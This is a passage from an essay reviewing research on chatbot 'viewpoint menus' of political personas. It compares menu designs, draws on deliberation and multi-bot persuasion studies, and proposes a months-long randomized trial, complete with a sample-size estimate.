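The effect of discussion may also depend on how familiar the issue is. Discussion changed opinions less on the New Haven airport, which the main local newspaper had covered in 74 articles in a year, than on revenue sharing, which it had covered in seven. This suggests that menus might have small effects, since they are meant for issues people have already heard a lot about. But Republicans in Dallas changed their minds more about immigration, which is very familiar to American voters, than about most other subjects. They may have heard a lot about immigration but rarely heard a careful case from the other side.

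In the Finnish experiment, people who learned more about immigration didn't change their opinions more. The share of correct answers rose from 43% to 63%, and the gains came on questions that the briefing had covered. Like-minded and mixed groups improved by almost the same amount. But opponents of immigration changed their opinions more in mixed groups, and more still if one of the members was an immigrant.

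Hearing other people's views can also change opinions without hardening them. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied Americans who discussed the federal budget at randomly assigned tables. Participants' opinions shifted with the mix of views at their table, but not in the way group polarisation theory predicts.

A human moderator seems easier to replace. Software moderated the climate poll, which still produced large changes, although no groups had human moderators for comparison. Moderation probably matters, because Finnish participants in mixed groups who felt that others interrupted or dominated were less likely to become favourable to immigration. Personas can take turns perfectly, so a menu may need little moderation to avoid that problem.

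People don't seem to need human company to get better at judging facts, since Rahman's judges improved while talking only to machines. Lira Luttges and colleagues' simulated Republican also produced a brief increase in warmth without it, nearly as large as the 13 points Democrats gained in Dallas. But a persona can't be affected by the policy under discussion, the way the immigrant in the Finnish groups was.

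None of these experiments isolates the effect of requiring people to consider both sides, which may be the most important feature that a menu lacks. Even Rahman's judges were paid volunteers who had to complete three rounds and write down their reasons. Users shown both cases by side-by-side personas can still read only one.

The Finnish researchers had trouble getting people to attend, even with a €90 gift certificate. They invited 183 supporters of immigration and 183 opponents, and 121 supporters and 86 opponents came. The opponents who stayed away held stronger views than those who attended. Opponents also changed most, so the discussions missed many of the people they might have influenced. A menu that offers no reward would probably miss even more of them.

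## How the design of the menu changes the result

A menu's designers can make sure that every user hears both sides, or they can leave that to chance. Two chatbots that both offer "a choice of viewpoints" could therefore have opposite effects on the same user's beliefs.

### What the designers have to decide

Ghosh and colleagues list eight ways in which interfaces with several personas can differ, drawing partly on online role-playing games. Six of them matter most for political menus:

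- How many personas answer. Games in which a player controls a group of characters typically keep three to five voices active, because people can follow only so many at once.
- How much the personas differ. If they share the same values and vary only in tone, they may reinforce what the user already thinks.
- Whether the answers appear together or in turn. A compromise is one main answer, with dissent available on request.
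- How the labels describe each persona. It could have a name, a colour, an ideology or a role such as "sceptic".
- How much users can change. Some menus might offer a fixed list, while others let users edit personas or add their own.
- Who draws up the list, which could be the company, each user or a community of users.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that people who write their own list may invite "only friction they find comfortable". A supporter of rent control could add a mild landlord who gives in quickly, then feel that she has heard the other side. A reader of Hall's *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* suggested letting people describe their own politics if no persona fits, for example as "social progressive but economic conservative". This would help people whose views cross party lines, but a user who writes a persona to match herself will find that it agrees with her more often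 than any persona on a fixed list.

Giving users control over the list can also be useful. *Perspectra* (2025) found that people developing research ideas thought more critically when they could choose which AI experts to consult than when the experts all talked in a group chat. The study had only 18 participants, and their task did not involve political loyalties.

Ghosh and colleagues also warn of "persona fatigue", in which users learn to predict an opposing persona's objections and start to discount them. Nobody knows how fast this happens, because researchers have hardly studied people who use several personas for weeks or months.

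### Several personas with one opinion

Adding personas can make a menu more one-sided if they all agree. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five bots. The bots took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Every group's bots used the same script, so five bots divided up the arguments that one bot made alone.

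When the bots disagreed with participants, people who talked to three bots moved 0.51 points towards the bots' side on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from its side. Three bots also moved opinions more than a single bot did on one of the two topics, but not on the other. Five bots were no more persuasive than three, and some people rejected their arguments.

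When the bots agreed with participants, opinions became 0.25 points more extreme with one bot, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. The one-bot result didn't differ clearly from either of the others, so extremity didn't simply rise with the number of agreeing bots. Each group had only about 30 people. The five-bot group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and Song and colleagues found that younger people were easier to influence.

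Ghosh and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence about bots with "distinct stances", but all the bots in a conversation took the same stance. It is better evidence of how a menu could mislead users when most of its personas agree. For example, a libertarian, a traditional conservative and a centrist might all oppose rent control, outnumbering a socialist three to one. A user could take the majority as a sign of who is right, even though one model wrote all four answers. An operator could avoid this by showing one persona for each position on the question instead of one for each ideology.

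### Four menus compared

The table compares Hall's three designs with a fourth, in which an agreeing persona must also give the best opposing case. The last column refers to the four premises behind the worry about menus: that users pick personas that agree with them, that those personas are one-sided, that agreement hardens users' beliefs, and that the realistic alternative would have done better.

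| Design | Who hears dissent | Effort for the user | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona chosen in advance | Users who pick an opposing persona | One choice, then none | None |
| Neutral answer first | Everyone, if the neutral answer includes it | A click to hear a persona | The fourth, because everyone still gets the default answer |
| Side by side | Everyone who reads more than one answer | Several answers to every question | The first, because nobody has to pick a side |
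| Agreeing persona plus opposing case | Everyone who reads the whole answer | One longer answer | The second, because the answer has two sides |

No layout directly changes the third premise, which is about how people react to agreement once they hear it.

### Choosing in advance

How often users choose a persona matters, even if they pick agreeing ones at the same rate. Suppose 75% of picks go to agreeing personas. If 100 users each pick once and keep that persona, 75 of them never hear an opposing one. If they pick again for every question, and each pick is independent, only about 6 will get through ten questions without hearing an opposing persona. Real users would be more consistent than that, so the true number would probably fall between 6 and 75.

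This design takes the least effort once the user has chosen, but that is also its weakness, because users may not revisit their choice. Hall points out that most chatbot conversations aren't political, so picking a persona beforehand may feel like a chore. He leaves open how often users should renew their choice. An operator could ask them to choose again at the start of each political conversation.

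The effect of this kind of menu on users' beliefs depends almost entirely on how candid its agreeing personas are. The same is true of He and colleagues' fact-checking bots, which participants had to keep for all eight headlines.

### A neutral answer first

With this design, everyone reads the default answer and a few people read more. If 10 of 100 users accept the invitation to read more and 75% of them choose a viewpoint they already agree with, seven or eight read more from their own side and two or three read the other. The menu then has little effect, and the quality of the default answer matters far more.

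That helps if the default answer resembles Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which moderated people's choices, but does harm if the default already leans towards the user's view, as some of the audited chatbots do. An agreeing persona would also answer last, and could use its answer to rebut the neutral one.

The wording of the invitation may help broaden users' views a little. Hall's example offers an "LGBTQ+ Rights lens" and a "conservative social values lens" together, so users who click on neither still learn that there are two sides and roughly what each cares about.

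### Side by side

People shown answers side by side don't necessarily read the ones they disagree with. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, tracked people's eye movements while they used either a system that staged a debate between AI personas on a controversial topic or a search system that found material for two opposing stances. The debate didn't significantly increase attention to opposing views or shift people away from their prior beliefs. It did offer some protection against bias from people's own thinking habits.

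Shi and colleagues published these results in 2025 after completely reanalyzing the data. Both systems showed two sides, so the experiment doesn't show how either compares with a single answer that agrees with the user. The results suggest that presenting the two sides as a conversation between characters adds little by itself.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) also set out to design a system of several AI agents that would burst filter bubbles. They presented their paper, *See Widely, Think Wisely*, at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

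People may read both sides more willingly when they can pick individual items. In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot, Infobot, that offered eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four were mainstream, and four opposed action on climate change or called it a hoax. Participants had to read summaries of at least four articles, so they could have stuck to one side.

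In the first study, 84 Americans with strong beliefs in conspiracy theories chose mainstream articles about as often as 93 people without such beliefs (55% and 57% of the time). The conspiracy believers trusted Infobot more, rating it 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.4 among the others.

However, the two groups were about equally likely to think that humans cause global warming, so the mainstream articles probably didn't challenge many of the conspiracy believers. The believers also spent less time than the other group on three of the four mainstream articles, perhaps partly because they were younger on average.

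Dubey and colleagues then recruited people who believed in conspiracies about climate change specifically. They also trusted Infobot more than non-believers did, but only 58 participants qualified, and a survey malfunction prevented the researchers from comparing what the two groups read. Neither study measured whether anyone's beliefs changed.

Side-by-side answers also take the most effort. Hall expects some users to find several outputs at once frustrating, and he notes that choosing which two perspectives to show can be hard. For rent control, the seemingly obvious pair of a socialist and a libertarian would leave out someone who wants to protect current tenants and also build many more homes.

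### An agreeing persona with the other side's best case

If each persona had to present the best opposing case, users who picked one that agreed with them would still hear dissent. Nobody seems to have tested this design on politics, but several experiments suggest what it would need to work.

A token objection probably isn't enough to moderate people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, which did moderate them, raised about three objections for every eight arguments. Their more sycophantic version raised about two for every eight and hardly changed people's choices.

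The persona can still sound friendly, because validation alone did little to make people more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

Instructing a persona to win the argument encourages it to choose weak objections to its own view. It would be safer for the operator to generate the opposing case using the opposing persona's instructions, then ask people who hold that opposing view whether they would argue it that way.

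The remaining difficulty is making the opposing case compulsory. If users can switch it off, those who most dislike dissent will probably do so, but if they can't, some may leave for a chatbot that never contradicts them. Kim and colleagues' participants were less satisfied when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, but a persona that takes the user's side and then reports the objections should annoy people less.

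### One answer that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues propose a rival to the menu, which is a single answer that people on both sides approve of. They define political neutrality in two steps:

1. Discard any answer if another one would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
2. From these, choose the answer for which the two sides' approval is closest.

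If *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) are the two sides' average approval of an answer *y*, the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|.

The table shows average approval across all 20 issues, from 0 (everyone strongly disapproves) to 1 (everyone strongly approves).

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
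| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers got almost equal approval from the two sides, but they fail the first step because both sides preferred the two-paragraph answers. When Stray and colleagues applied the test to each issue separately, the two-paragraph answer won on 12 of the 20 issues.

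Adding the other side's paragraph lowered approval only slightly on average, but the effect varied widely between issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues think these readers objected to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin." A persona that agrees with the user but must also present the opposing case would probably lose the most users on the same issues.

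Fairness scores dropped by no more than 2% on average when an answer included a paragraph giving the other side's view. Evidently, many people think an answer is fair even when they would have enjoyed a one-sided one slightly more.

Unlike a menu, this design doesn't require users to choose, and it shows everyone an opposing view with little extra reading. But Stray and colleagues measured approval, not learning. A reader might approve of a two-paragraph answer after skimming the paragraph she disagrees with, and a short paragraph can't teach her much about the other side.

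They prefer one source that everyone trusts to several that rival groups trust, though they accept that there are good arguments for AI built for advocacy. A company could offer both by giving the two-paragraph answer by default and inviting users to hear more from either side.

### Who writes the personas

Political groups know their own views best, which is a good reason to let them write their own personas. But they also want to win people over, so a landlords' association would probably write a persuasive persona and might leave out the instruction to admit when the evidence favours tenants.

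Each group could supply its values, priorities and the arguments it is proudest of, while the operator sets the same rules for every persona on accuracy, conceding points and how to treat users who disagree. The groups could then reject a draft that misrepresents them, but not remove facts they dislike.

Another commenter on Hall's post suggested that an outside body, ideally one specialising in ethics, should own all the personas, so that AI companies wouldn't have to. This would protect the companies from some criticism, but people who distrust the outside body would distrust every persona on the menu. It also wouldn't settle who speaks for a divided group. Conservatives who want free markets and conservatives who want tariffs would write quite different personas, so a single "conservative" option would have to favour one view or blur the two.

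Ghosh and colleagues point out that a set of personas can look diverse in one place and lack important voices in another. An American menu with a libertarian and a progressive would be of limited use to a voter in a country where the main dispute is over language or religion.

### Whether all personas should share the same facts

An operator could give every persona a common set of facts that none of them may contradict. For a question about rent control, the software would first collect the city's housing figures and the main research findings, then send the same material to each persona. The socialist and libertarian personas would still disagree about what matters and what to do, but they would agree on facts such as the number of homes for rent.

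In a study by He and colleagues, the right-leaning bot searched its own set of outlets and was less accurate than the left-leaning bot, which is one reason to hold every viewpoint on a menu to the same minimum standard.

Balance can mislead when a menu has no minimum standard of evidence for the views it includes. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, quotes Shreya Dubey's warning that balance on issues like climate change "is not a neutral act in itself". Infobot gave claims that climate change is a hoax the same space as mainstream science, which may be why conspiracy believers liked it. A minimum standard would probably reduce their trust in it.

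The strongest objection is that whoever sets the floor could bring back the slant that users came to the menu to escape. This is a serious problem for questions on which experts disagree. One way to limit it is to sort claims into three kinds:

- Matters of record, such as last year's average rent, which every persona must report in the same way.
- Disputed estimates, such as how many homes a rent cap would remove from the market. Personas could argue for different figures but would have to give the range found in research.
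- Judgments of value, such as whether current tenants matter more than future ones, on which the operator would set no limits.

Some claims would be hard to classify, and the operator would need to publish its decisions so that outsiders could challenge them. Publishing the sources too would help people catch mistakes that every persona repeats.

A ban on false statements also isn't enough. Costello and colleagues found that an AI could promote conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims by leaving out context. Every persona would therefore also have to mention a few required facts, especially those that count against its own side.

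A persona that simulates a group's beliefs needs a slightly different rule. If a user asks why some people reject vaccines, an accurate portrayal has to include false beliefs. The persona could report those as beliefs and add what the evidence shows.

### The missing trial

None of these studies followed people who could choose political personas freely for months. A trial could do this by randomly assigning a chatbot's willing users to get default answers, answers covertly fitted to their inferred politics, or a viewpoint menu. Users would agree beforehand to a test of different kinds of answers but learn the details only at the end, because the personalisation would no longer be covert if those getting the fitted answers knew about it earlier.

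The trial could run like this:

1. Before it starts, everyone rates their position and certainty on several issues and says which persona they would want if they had a menu. The researchers mix this last question in with others so that it attracts less notice.
2. For six months, the software records which personas the menu group opens, for which questions, and how long they stay. It shows the options in random order, because people may tend to click on the first one.
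3. After one, three and six months, everyone answers the questions about their views again. They also say which other chatbots they use, since some may have left for one that always agrees with them.
4. A final survey three months after the trial ends tests whether any effects last.

The ratings would show each person's position and how extreme it is. To measure certainty, the researchers would ask people how sure they are, then show everyone the same new evidence and measure how much their positions change. To measure knowledge of the other side, they would ask people to write down their opponents' reasons and have real opponents judge the answers, as in Brand and colleagues' test. They would also ask people to estimate how many opponents hold each view.

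The analysis should include everyone in the menu group, even people who never open the menu. Otherwise the researchers would be comparing politically engaged menu users with ordinary users of the default. They can also use the question about preferred personas to compare people across all three groups who said they wanted a persona that agreed with them.

The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

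15.7 × (SD ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

people. If extremity has an SD of 12 points after allowing for people's starting views, detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 2,260 people per group. If 30% drop out, the researchers need to recruit about 9,700 in total. Even then, if only one in five members of the menu group ever opened the menu, it would have to change those users by 5 points to move the group's average by 1.

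This is a lot of people for a university but few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. News organisations have also shown that such work is possible. The Washington Post ran an experiment with AI search for *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) and gave researchers anonymous records of readers' clicks. According to the paper's subtitle, AI search diversified readers' collective attention and increased their consumption of shared information.

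With more participants, the researchers could split the menu group among the four designs. The same trial could answer other questions Hall has, including whether people prefer to choose a persona before or during a conversation, and how much less they use a chatbot that makes them choose. The records would also show whether opposing personas lose their effect as users get used to them.

Whether the menu appears to entrench beliefs might depend on which of the two comparison groups is used. Suppose average extremity rises by 0.5 points with the default answer, 1 point with the menu and 2 points with covert personalisation. Critics could correctly say that the menu entrenched people more than the default did, and defenders that it entrenched them half as much as covert personalisation. The right comparison depends on what the company would offer without a menu.
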